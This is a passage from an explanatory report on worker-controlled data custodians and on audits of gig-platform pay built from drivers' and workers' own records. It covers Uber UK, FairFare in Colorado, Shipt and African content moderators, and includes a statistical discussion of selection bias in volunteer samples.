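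Hashed codes make it easier to delete a departing driver's data. In the Oxford arrangement, Worker Info Exchange could find the driver's code and ask the researchers to delete those rows, which would be difficult if nobody could link the rows to a person. In a secure environment, the custodian could delete them itself. The custodian should tell members in advance when it will freeze the dataset for each audit, and it should avoid publishing a new average after a single departure, because comparing it with the old one could reveal that driver's figure.

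### Demands from police and employers

Police investigating a robbery might ask the custodian which drivers were nearby. The custodian can refuse an informal request, but its promises to members don't override a valid court order. Its best protection is to hold less data, for example by deleting exact locations when an audit no longer needs them, although this also removes evidence that a later auditor might want to check.

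An employer could seek records through a lawsuit, for example by asking a court to order disclosure of the files behind a pay claim. Pooling records makes such a demand more intrusive. If a driver has contributed records from both Uber and a rival app, each company could learn about the driver's work for the other. The custodian should store the files separately, challenge demands that go beyond the dispute, and warn the member whenever the law permits.

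### Who pays for a leak

If someone steals the auditor's copy, both the auditor and the custodian may have duties to the workers. In the EU and the UK, an organisation responsible for the data must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The agreement should therefore require the auditor to alert the custodian at once, and should settle who contacts the workers and who pays compensation.

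An organization that hands data to someone else may still be responsible for protecting it. Delacroix and Lawrence cite the credit agency Equifax, whose American parent company processed UK consumers' data for its British arm. After hackers broke into the parent's network, the UK regulator fined the British arm £500,000, the maximum at the time, for not making sure that its parent protected the data.

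A small custodian might be unable to pay compensation for a leak. MIDATA (2019), the statutes of a Swiss health data cooperative, limits liability for the cooperative's debts to its own assets. Each member buys one share for 40 Swiss francs and owes nothing more. If a drivers' cooperative copied these terms, a thousand members would contribute 40,000 francs, which would not cover much if their location histories leaked.

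### Whether permission in advance saves time

The theory of data trusts predicts that an auditor will start sooner when one body has already negotiated access. Delacroix and Lawrence illustrate this with supermarket loyalty cards. A trust could set conditions in advance under which medical researchers may use its members' purchase records, which would make it easier for the researchers to get data from several shops.

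Actual practice varies widely. GPAI, an international partnership on AI, describes a range from individual consent for each use to negotiation by a cooperative.

Driver's Seat closely matched the theory. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute report that members consented when they joined the app, and the board then approved each release. At least 51% of the board were workers, and individual members kept only the right to withdraw. An applicant had to persuade only the board, but received only aggregate data.

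MIDATA, founded in 2015, chose the opposite approach. People can store copies of their health data there without becoming members. Nobody, including the cooperative, may access an account holder's data without that person's explicit and informed consent, even if the data is anonymised. MIDATA also prohibits paying people for access to their data, to avoid ethically dubious incentives. An elected ethics council reviews each project and advises the board, which decides. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute say the general assembly also votes on each project, but the statutes do not require this.

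Under these rules, an applicant could wait more than four months before the first account holder is asked for consent. The board has to meet only four times a year. It must give at least 20 days' notice of an ordinary meeting of the ethics council, and the council has another 20 days to report its decisions. Both bodies can also decide in writing and finish much sooner.

MIDATA has supported research while relying on individual consent. A pollen allergy study that used its platform had 8,100 registered app users by July 2018. People opened an account as they began using the study's app, so the study could recruit them and arrange access to their data at the same time. That would be harder in an audit of last year's pay, because the auditor needs replies from couriers who may have changed jobs or phone numbers. MIDATA remains active, and its *My Data* states that MIDATA logs each access and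 that members can withdraw their data at any time.

Neither the account of Driver's Seat nor the Oxford study reports how long an auditor waited, so the predicted gain in speed is untested. The Oxford case suggests that permission may not be the main delay, since advance permission would not have made Uber reply faster. The researchers used replies from Uber that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024, and they credit Worker Info Exchange's long effort to mobilise drivers and press platforms for answers.

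It is also unclear how much a member can authorise in advance. Delacroix and Lawrence note that the GDPR's preamble lets people consent to an area of research without naming each study. A university audit of "pay and the allocation of work" could plausibly rely on this, but a union's lawyers or a commercial auditor would have a weaker case. A custodian could therefore ask new members for standing consent to releasing noisy averages and to university research in a secure environment, and ask them again whenever an auditor wants a copy of their records.

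## What audits based on workers' records have found

Audits based on workers' own records have mostly examined pay. Researchers have used such records to study Uber drivers' pay in the UK, Uber's share of fares in Colorado, and a new pay formula at Shipt, an American grocery delivery service. In 2026 another team extended the approach beyond app-based work to content moderators, who review posts and videos for social media companies.

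### Uber drivers' hourly pay in the UK

Binns and colleagues compared British Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing. Uber introduced it in London in February 2023, and drivers and Worker Info Exchange say it had reached the rest of the UK by that summer.

An hourly wage depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. From 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

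After adjusting for inflation, the researchers found that pay fell by both measures:

| Average hourly pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Dividing the tribunal figure by Uber's gives a rough estimate of the share of drivers' logged-in time that Uber counted as work, which fell from 60% to 53%. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits between jobs, which Uber does not count as work. The team also measured waiting time directly and found that it had risen by more than an hour a week since 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

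These averages cover a changing group of drivers, and those who joined after the switch earned more per hour than those who had stayed, which raised the later average. The researchers therefore also looked at the 114 drivers who had records for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing and 21 earned more. Average hourly earnings for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike those in the table, are not adjusted for inflation.

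It is unclear what separated the 21 drivers from the 93. The researchers found no clear difference in hours worked or years of experience. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the jobs Uber offered, and more of their trips paid them about 76% of the fare, but neither difference was large. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the switch and diverged afterwards. Some divergence was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the drivers by how their pay changed.

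### How an unchanged average hid the change

Before dynamic pricing, Uber kept 25% of every fare. Afterwards it still kept 25% on average, which supports the company's claim that its share had stayed stable, but its median share had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

A few very low rates can hold down an average while most rates rise. If Uber's take rates on five trips were 3%, 29%, 29%, 29% and 35%, the average would be 25% and the median 29%.

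An average of percentages also gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. Suppose a driver makes two trips, with fares of £10 and £50:

| | Fixed commission | Dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the £10 fare | 25% (£2.50) | 10% (£1) |
| Uber's share of the £50 fare | 25% (£12.50) | 40% (£20) |
| Average take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Total that Uber keeps | £15 | £21 |

The average take rate is the same in both columns, but Uber keeps £6 more under dynamic pricing. The drivers' records showed this pattern. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) quotes Binns: "The higher the value of the trip, the more of a cut Uber takes."

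To measure the effect in pounds, the researchers calculated Uber's surplus, meaning the revenue a driver brings in per hour on a trip minus the driver's pay. It rose by 38%, from £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The surplus is larger than Uber's profit because Uber also pays for staff, computers and other overheads. The researchers do not say that they adjusted these figures for inflation. If they did not, the real increase was smaller.

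Binns and colleagues also found that drivers earned less per minute on the trips where Uber took the largest share, and they conclude that drivers are worse off when they choose high-value fares. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Uber's share is calculated from the fare and the driver's pay, so trips where the share is high tend to combine a high fare with low pay, even if fares and pay vary independently. Uber still received the extra money, but the pattern does not show that it deliberately paid drivers less for expensive trips.

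Uber rejected the study, saying in the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said its average weekly share had been stable for several years, though it varied between drivers and from week to week. The audit also found a stable average. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) also quotes Uber as saying that UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

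Worker Info Exchange estimated that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. According to TaxiPoint, it based this estimate on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20% to 30%, not on workers' records.

### Whether old trips could predict new pay

Drivers had complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. The model's variables included distance, duration, time of day and whether the trip involved an airport. They scored the model with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

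| Year of the training data | Year predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

Binns and colleagues emphasise the collapse between 2022 and 2023. They infer that drivers' experience lost much of its value when the pricing changed, and that drivers might gradually rebuild useful experience, since a model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 well.

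The last two rows weaken this interpretation. The researchers write that data from before 2022 gave consistently poor predictions for 2023 and 2024, but their results include several exceptions. If dynamic pricing had made older data useless, a model trained on trips from 2017 should have failed too. A score of −54 may instead mean that one of the variables changed its scale or meaning, as the fare column in Uber's exports did in February 2022. In a second version of the test, models trained on all trips up to 2022 scored about −3.1 for both 2023 and 2024. The data clearly changed, but the test is weak evidence of how much harder it became for drivers to predict their pay.

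### FairFare and Uber's share in Colorado

A drivers' union in Colorado tried and failed to get a transparency law passed in 2023. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the audit they ran with the union to produce independent figures before it tried again.

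The union was first interested in misleading bonus offers. To record them, drivers would have had to take a screenshot within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser then suggested examining the take rate, because passengers kept telling drivers about fares far higher than what the drivers received.

The researchers first proposed that passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that Uber might deactivate them if a passenger complained. The team instead used Argyle, a company that reads workers' pay accounts with their permission. One researcher also drove for Uber, so the team tested Argyle by taking rides with that driver, and the fares and payments it showed matched those for the rides. They left out Lyft because Argyle did not show what Lyft passengers paid.

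The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts contained 76,625 usable Uber rides from 2017 to 2024. For each ride, the researchers calculated

take rate = 100 × platform fees / (passenger's price − tip)

| Rides | Average price | Average fee | Average take rate | Most common take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $24.71 | $7.44 | 30% | Not reported |
| At surge prices | $30.64 | $10.38 | 31% | 39% (27% on other rides) |
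| To or from the airport | $58.74 | $17.31 | 29% | 29% (27% on other rides) |

Uber raises fares when demand is high, which it calls surge pricing. The most common take rate (the share of the fare Uber keeps) was 12 percentage points higher on surge rides than on others, so drivers often did not get their usual share of the higher price. The result for airport rides is less convincing, because their most common take rate was slightly higher than for other rides but their average was slightly below the average for all rides.

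The 30% average could be too high or too low. The researchers removed every ride on which Uber lost money, which raises the average. In the British study, such rides helped keep the average at 25%. But an average of percentages can again understate Uber's share of the money. If the average price of $24.71 includes the average tip of $2.82, as the other figures suggest, passengers paid an average of $21.89 before tips, and Uber's average fees of $7.44 were about 34% of that.

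Uber's take rate in the Colorado data peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024, which does not match the British trend. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that Uber was moving drivers to "upfront fares", which an algorithm calculates from several factors. Calacci and colleagues did not know when each area switched, so they could not compare rides before and after the change. If Colorado switched in early 2022, as many American markets did, Uber's take rate there fell over the next two years.

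Other American figures show a rise. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights, cites a study in which Uber's take rate rose from 32% to 42% after the switch. Definitions may explain part of the difference. NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates* (2025) defines the take rate as everything the driver does not receive. NELP objects that Uber subtracts taxes and operating expenses from its stated share but does not subtract fuel and maintenance from the drivers' share.

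FairFare's own results also changed as the project went on. More Perfect Union, an advocacy news organisation, reported preliminary figures in which the most common take rate was 53% on surge rides and 46% on other rides. In the paper, these rates are 39% and 27%. The early work involved a second drivers' group, which may account for some of the gap.

The records also showed that drivers had overestimated Uber's share of their fares. Before seeing their results, participants estimated that Uber kept 55%, but the actual figure for this group was 33%, still above the 21% they considered fair. According to Calacci and colleagues, organisers found averages less useful in public campaigning than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more.

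Uber does not appear to have responded publicly to FairFare's figures. It told The Markup that upfront fares give drivers "more control and choice", because they can see the pay and destination before accepting a trip. Uber called a separate survey, in which drivers criticised the system, a "one-sided narrative", according to the San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

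*FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that uses the same kind of payment history to help organisers estimate the wages a driver lost after a platform deactivated their account. The estimate could support an individual claim, but it does not test whether the software that led to the deactivation was fair.

### The Shipt Calculator

An average had already hidden a similar split at Shipt in 2020. Shipt, which the retailer Target owns, used to pay workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. It then switched to an undisclosed formula, which workers called V2. Shipt said V2 reflected the effort each order required.

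At first, organisers typed each order from workers' screenshots into a spreadsheet by hand. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining With the Black-Box*, describe the tool they built with the organisers and Coworker.org, a non-profit, to automate this work. It operated in five steps:

1. A worker texted screenshots of their pay history to a phone number.
2. Software read the value, pay, tip and delivery date of each order.
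3. The researchers calculated what the old formula would have paid for the same order.
4. If the actual pay was different, they classed the order as V2.
5. The worker could text a keyword to get their own results, such as how much more or less they would have earned under the old formula.

One worker received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55. The old formula would have paid $5.07 more, or $19.07 (5 + 0.075 × 187.55), so this was a V2 order.

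This design is stronger in one respect than the British comparison of pay before and after dynamic pricing. It applies two formulas to the same order, so changes in demand or in the workforce cannot explain the difference in pay. It was possible only because Shipt had published its old formula. The design cannot show whether V2 also changed which orders Shipt offered or which ones workers accepted.

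The software sometimes dropped a digit and read $16 as $6, which would have looked like a large pay cut. The researchers therefore removed orders whose pay and tip did not add up to the recorded total. They also excluded unusually large orders, and all orders from workers who had submitted fewer than ten. This left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

On average, V2 paid workers $0.57 more per order than the old formula would have. But about 41% of the workers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, so the losses were not random and did not even out.

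The researchers also estimated hourly pay, with less certainty. They counted each working day from the first delivery to the last, including any breaks or work for other apps. On that basis, 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage before tips.

Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) published the first results just before a three-day work stoppage. Shipt told The Verge (2020) that the report was "not an accurate representation", and had earlier said that average base pay remained consistent. Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* noted that the findings did not contradict that claim, since the first report estimated an average gain of $0.99 per order. The 2022 paper lowered that estimate to $0.57, but the share of workers who lost money barely changed.

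### Content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller audit, outside app-based work, that used access requests to obtain employment documents. The researchers helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their data from former employers. Three had worked for Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing company, and two for Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in the Netherlands. The researchers argued that the GDPR covered the moderators because the companies' data processing extended to Europe. Both companies replied, so the team did not have to test this argument in court.

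The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance required the moderators to use an online form that had a broken link and sent replies from a no-reply address. The moderators sent up to three follow-up requests when data was missing, but only one of them received anything more.

Four of the five obtained a contract or a letter setting out their conditions, and the two from Sama also obtained their non-disclosure agreements. Their employers had not given them copies when they were hired. Teleperformance's documents described two workers as customer service representatives, although both had also moderated content. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama's non-disclosure agreements required confidentiality for five years after a worker left, and Tighanimine and colleagues think the terms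 are broad enough to cover working hours and performance standards.

Comparing replies helped show what was missing. Sama sent one worker a copy of their non-disclosure agreement without the page containing eight of its 17 clauses, then supplied the page after a second request. Two people with similar jobs at Sama also received noticeably different sets of files.

This audit covered employment terms and revealed little about the software that monitored the moderators. The moderators knew that their employers tracked their performance but had never received their scores or an explanation of them. One file from Sama did contain an annual review, which gave the worker a performance rating of 0 and a pay rise. The five moderators had already spoken publicly about their work and cannot represent the industry. Their case shows that workers outside Europe can sometimes use European law to obtain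 records, and that an employer's reply may contain no useful logs.

### Who controlled the records

None of these projects tested a full data trust, and none gave workers a vote on each use of the data.

| Audit | Who held the records | Who governed their use | What workers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, UK | Worker Info Exchange, with a pseudonymised copy at Oxford | Worker Info Exchange and Oxford, by agreement | Whether to take part; 15 drivers also helped to choose the questions |
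| FairFare | The research team, after Argyle had collected them | The research team | Whether to take part, and deletion of their own records |
| Shipt | The researchers, on a Google database | The researchers and organisers | What to submit, and download or deletion of their own records |
| Content moderators | Each worker | Each worker | Which files to analyse and share |

The British audit came closest to the proposed arrangement, because an organisation outside both Uber and the university held the original files and agreed the terms of access. In Colorado, the union recruited the drivers and helped choose the question, but only the researchers could see every driver's records, and the union received reports and charts. At Shipt, organisers could export workers' data through links that expired after a few hours. Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that workers did not "own" the data and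 mention data trusts and cooperatives as possible remedies.

The moderators kept the most control. Each went through their own files with a sociologist and decided what to share. The sociologist then removed identifying details and compared the selected documents, and the group discussed the results. This protects privacy well, but it would be slow with 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips.

### What the companies had not disclosed

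British drivers used data access requests to recover the passenger fares that Uber had dropped from their weekly reports, but they got the fares months later and needed expert help. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers the average share of fares it kept each week. Drivers could not have learned from that average that Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips.

At Shipt, the screenshots showed when the new formula reached each worker. Some had V2 orders as early as February 2020, while others were still on the old formula in October. A few switched back and forth. The researchers found no pattern in the order of the rollout, and workers could not tell from the app which formula had set their pay.

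In its replies, Teleperformance disclosed what kinds of records it kept and for how long. It told one moderator that it held employment data for five years after a worker left. It told another that it had deleted performance reviews, attendance records and logs of computer use, because it kept these for only 12 or 20 months after deactivating a worker's account. Current employees can now ask for these records by name before the company deletes them.

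None of the audits obtained the software or its full rules, so none could explain why some workers lost pay while their colleagues gained.

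## What records from volunteers can prove

The British audit of Uber's pay used 1.5 million trips from only 258 drivers, and FairFare used 76,625 trips from only 45. All of these drivers chose to take part, so their records could suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when people who supply data differ from those who do not. Calacci and colleagues report that platforms often dismiss workers' evidence as cherry-picked. That is a strong objection to some findings, but it is irrelevant to others.

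### Many trips from few drivers

A driver's thousandth trip adds little to what an auditor knows about drivers in general, because it reflects the same car, neighbourhood and habits as the first 999. How little depends on *r*, the share of the variation between trips that comes from lasting differences between drivers. If *n* drivers supply *m* trips each, their records are worth about as much as this number of trips by different drivers:

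*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The 45 Colorado drivers supplied 76,625 trips, or about 1,700 each. If *r*, the correlation between trips by the same driver, were 5%, those trips would provide as much information as about 890 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many trips from the same drivers would raise that figure only to 899, while recruiting another 45 drivers would double it.

This calculation still assumes a random sample of drivers. When drivers volunteer, self-selection adds an error that recording more trips cannot reduce.

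### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) gives an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, such as hourly pay, across the population. Rho (ρ) is the correlation between joining the sample and the outcome. It is positive if better-paid drivers are more likely to join, negative if worse-paid drivers are, and zero if pay makes no difference. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to join, provided the recorded values are correct.

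Binns and colleagues put the number of Uber drivers in the UK at 100,000, so their 258 volunteers were 0.258% of the population. The middle term is then √(0.99742 / 0.00258), or about 19.7. A correlation of 0.01 would shift the average by about 0.2 standard deviations. Assuming drivers' hourly pay has a standard deviation of £4, the error would be about 80p an hour.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be as far off:

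*f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²)

For the 258 drivers and a correlation of 0.01, the answer is about 26.

A modest difference in who joins is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose half of all Uber drivers have a grievance about pay. In a perfectly balanced sample, 129 of the 258 drivers would have one. If a grievance made drivers one and a half times as likely to join, the correlation would be about 0.01, and about 154 would have one. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who signed up with Worker Info Exchange may have been more likely to have already had problems with Uber.

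### Whether a bigger membership helps

The effect of recruiting more drivers depends on what happens to the correlation. The table compares two possibilities for a population of 100,000.

| Members | Share of drivers | Multiplier | Error if the correlation stays at 0.01 | Effective sample size at that correlation | Error if a grievance still makes joining 1.5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
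| 258 | 0.258% | 19.7 | 0.20σ | 26 | 0.20σ |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4.4 | 0.04σ | 526 | 0.20σ |
| 20,000 | 20% | 2 | 0.02σ | 2,500 | 0.20σ |
| 50,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.01σ | 10,000 | 0.20σ |

The encouraging figures in the middle columns depend on recruitment becoming much fairer as the custodian grows. At 50% membership, a correlation of 0.01 means drivers with a grievance are only about 2% more likely to join than other drivers. The last column is more realistic if the custodian keeps recruiting in the same way. In that column, 60% of members have a grievance at every size, and even 50,000 members give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 25 randomly chosen drivers.

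Adding volunteers can then make the result more misleading, because the usual margin of error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. In the last column, the average for 258 drivers is wrong by about three standard errors, and the average for 5,000 is wrong by 14.

An auditor can't estimate the correlation between joining and pay from the volunteers alone, because all of them joined. Uber has the outside figure the auditor would need. If it published average hourly pay for all its UK drivers and stated how it defined working time, anyone could calculate how much the average for the 258 volunteers differed.

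### How typical the 258 drivers were

Binns and colleagues compared their volunteers with figures from Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private hire drivers.

| Age | Volunteers | London private hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 23% | 6% |
| 30–39 | 35% | 26% |
| 40–49 | 28% | 36% |
| 50 and over | 14% | 32% |

They describe the sample as slightly younger than the population. Compared with TfL's figures, that is an understatement, because the sample has almost four times the expected share of drivers in their twenties. But TfL's figures include many people who never drive for Uber. A 2019 study of a random sample from Uber's own records found that 52% of drivers were under 40, much closer to the volunteers' 58%. More recent licensing data still shows an older workforce. TaxiPoint's *The Trade Is Retiring* reports that only 30.1% of London's 104,776 private hire drivers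 were 40 or younger in January 2026.

An auditor could correct for age by giving each volunteer over 50 a weight of about 2.3 (32 / 14) and each one in their twenties a weight of about 0.26 (6 / 23). The unequal weights would make the 258 drivers about as informative as 184 with equal weights. The weights would not correct for grievances or anything else that affects who joins. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in a Facebook survey in India. Even after weighting for age and gender, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. The survey had about 25,000 respondents in a typical week and overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points, while a telephone survey of about 2,700 people was off by 16 percentage points.

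The gender mix looks closer, with 4% women among the volunteers and 3% in TfL's figures, but that 4% is only about ten women. Even a random sample of that size would give their average hourly pay a margin of error of about £2.50, again assuming a standard deviation of £4.

Uber's *Gender Pay Gap Report 2025* (2026) covers all drivers engaged on one day in April 2025. In London, women made up about 1.5% of drivers overall, 3.1% of the lowest-paid quarter and 0.7% of the highest-paid quarter. The median woman there earned 11.1% less per hour than the median man. At £16 an hour, that gap is about £1.80, too small to detect reliably from ten women's records. In the rest of England and Wales, the median woman earned 0.7% more than the median man.

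Uber published these figures because the law requires it. London United Busways' *2025 Gender Pay Gap Report* explains that regulations from 2017 oblige private employers with at least 250 employees to report their gender pay gap. Uber's figures have limits too, because the company calculated them itself and its report doesn't define drivers' working hours or explain why the gap is so much wider in London.

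### Findings that do not need a typical sample

One verified trip is enough to prove that a practice exists. If the records show that Uber kept more than half of a fare, it has done so at least once, however unusual the driver. The records can also show how often this happened to the volunteers, but not how often it happens to all drivers.

A single exception can disprove a company's claim about all its workers. For example, an authentic record showing one courier with a "rating" of 4.2 would refute Foodinho's claim that every courier had the default 4.5. Self-selection helps find such exceptions, because people with unusual experiences have more reason to come forward.

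Finding no exception proves much less than finding one. If 258 randomly chosen drivers all had the expected value, an auditor could be 95% confident that exceptions affected fewer than about 1.2% of drivers (3 / 258). A sample of volunteers does not justify that confidence, because the affected workers might have lost their accounts and be hard to reach.

Comparisons over time are also more reliable than averages, because a constant bias cancels out when you subtract one figure from another. The American version of the Facebook survey got the share of vaccinated adults wrong by a median of 12.8 percentage points, but the weekly change by only 0.7. Part of that improvement is expected because weekly changes are small. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the effective sample size was also larger for the weekly change, at about 10,000 instead of 15. The survey correctly showed that women were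 more likely than men to be vaccinated, although it underestimated the difference. *Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that no single number can summarise a survey's suitability for every purpose, and that Meng's correlation does not help to judge whether a survey can track trends.

The 114 Uber drivers with records from before and after dynamic pricing make an even stronger comparison, because they were the same people throughout. The comparison is biased only if joining was related to the *change* in pay. Joining may have been related to it, because Uber sent the files after the new pricing had begun, and a driver whose pay had just fallen had an extra reason to ask for them. Drivers who quit when their pay fell would not have had the full two years of records, which biased the comparison in the other direction.

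In the group, 93 drivers lost hourly pay and 21 gained. If long-standing drivers in general had split evenly, those who lost pay would have had to be about 4.4 times as likely to end up in the group as those who gained (93 / 21). Selection bias that large seems unlikely, so the records are good evidence that most drivers who worked throughout the period lost hourly pay. They are weaker evidence about the size of the average loss.

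### Findings that volunteers cannot support alone

Selection bias is most likely to distort estimates of an average for the whole workforce. Calacci and colleagues cite a study by the campaign group Rideshare Drivers United, which analysed 12,000 rides by 55 California drivers and put their earnings at $6.20 an hour after expenses. The figure may be accurate for those 55, but one cannot tell from their rides whether it is close to the average for all California drivers.

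Even if every driver joined, causes would still be hard to establish. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand, traffic, the workforce and drivers' behaviour may have changed at the same time. They do attribute the new variation in take rates directly to dynamic pricing, since Uber had previously taken a fixed percentage.

The number of private hire drivers in London rose by 4.7%, from 101,535 in 2022/23 to 106,267 the year after, according to TfL's *Licensing information* (2025). If Uber's workforce had grown at the same rate and passengers had taken the same number of trips, each driver would have had about 4.5% fewer trips. That could account for roughly a third of the 14% fall in hourly pay when waiting time counts as work. Uber's workforce may have grown faster. According to City A.M.'s *Uber's driver numbers doubled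 since landmark court ruling*, Uber said that more than 100,000 UK drivers were earning on the app each week, 85% more than at the time of the 2021 ruling. Uber decides how many drivers to admit, so it could be responsible for longer waits even if its pricing formula did not cause them.

London switched to the new pricing first, so comparing it with a city that switched later could separate the effect of the pricing from other causes of changes in pay. Suppose hourly pay fell by £2.00 in London in spring 2023 and by £1.20 in a city that still had the old system. The 80p difference would estimate the effect of the new pricing, provided pay in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Uber never announced exactly when each area switched, so a custodian would have to work out the dates from its members' records.

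Claims about who gets which job need the most data, because a driver's own file leaves out the jobs offered to others. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they suspected Uber of sending them fewer jobs after they turned some down. Simply comparing waiting times would not show whether they were right, because drivers probably turn down more jobs where and when business is poor anyway.

An experiment could answer that narrower question using only the volunteers' records. On randomly chosen days, each volunteer would decline the first two jobs offered, and the auditor would compare waiting times over the rest of the shift with those on other days. As Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) explain in *Six Statistical Senses*, random assignment balances the groups statistically, even on factors that nobody has thought of. Volunteers would lose some income, which the custodian might have to replace. The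 experiment would not show whether the software favours particular drivers.

### Matching the question to the records

The table sets out what each kind of question requires. The examples come from ride-hailing and delivery.

| Audit question | Records needed | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the platform ever kept more than half of a fare? | Fare and payment for a verified trip | One worker |
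| Is a claim about "every" worker false? | The relevant field and the exact claim | One verified exception |
| Did members' pay fall after a change? | Pay and hours before and after | The same members in both periods; the answer applies to them |
| Did the change cause the fall? | The same, plus the date each area switched | Members in areas that switched at different times |
| Do workers who decline jobs wait longer? | Offers, responses and waiting times | Volunteers who decline at random |
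| What does the average worker earn? | Pay and hours | A few hundred workers chosen at random |
| Do women earn less than men? | Pay, hours and gender | Random samples of women and men, drawn separately |
| Does the software favour some workers? | Candidates, ranking and outcome for each job | Everyone the software considered, for a random sample of jobs |

An audit has to sample women and men separately because so few drivers are women. Estimating women's average pay to within about 50p would take a sample of roughly 250 women, if the standard deviation is £4. Because women are 1.5% of drivers, a single random sample would need nearly 17,000 drivers to include that many women.

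### Better coverage

A union could negotiate an agreement that enrols every worker in the custodian unless they opt out. This would weaken the link between having a grievance and joining. It would also cap the possible damage. For a yes-or-no question on which the workforce is evenly split, Meng's formulas imply that once more than half of workers belong, the error cannot exceed

50 × (1 − *f*) / *f* percentage points

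The limit on the error is 12.5 points at 80% membership and 5.6 at 90%, even if everyone who opted out would have given the same answer. At 50% membership it is 50 points, which is no protection. Data protection law in the EU and the UK does not treat silence as consent, so a custodian enrolling workers by default would need another lawful ground, and probably new legislation.

High coverage should be easier to reach in a single warehouse or office than across a national platform, though these audits did not test this. If 45 of the 50 pickers on a shift join, the 5.6-point limit applies. The result would describe only that shift, and the vendor's other customers might use different settings.

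The alternative is a legal duty on companies to supply random samples. It could work like this:

1. The company lodges a sealed list of codes for all its workers with a regulator.
2. The regulator then picks 400 codes at random, so the company cannot know in advance whose records it will have to produce.
3. The company supplies those workers' pseudonymised records to a secure environment.
4. The auditor compares them with the volunteers' records.

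Under the same £4 assumption, an average for 400 randomly chosen drivers would have a margin of error of about 40p an hour. That is half the 80p bias that the earlier table shows is possible even with 20,000 volunteers. The auditor could also use the random sample to estimate how unusual the volunteers are. The volunteers' records would still be useful for questions that need more detail or screenshots. *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) similarly concludes that a volunteer sample works better as a supplement to a random sample than as a replacement for one.

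The 400 workers would not have volunteered, so the law would have to authorise the use of their data and protect it. The company could also leave people off the list, but the regulator could check for omissions using tax or licensing records.

New York and Chicago already require platforms to disclose trip data, and Calacci and colleagues note that researchers have used it to reveal price discrimination. These datasets avoid the problem of relying on volunteers, but they contain little about how the algorithms operate or about the bonuses and other game-like features that platforms use to influence drivers.

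## Conflicts of interest, membership and money

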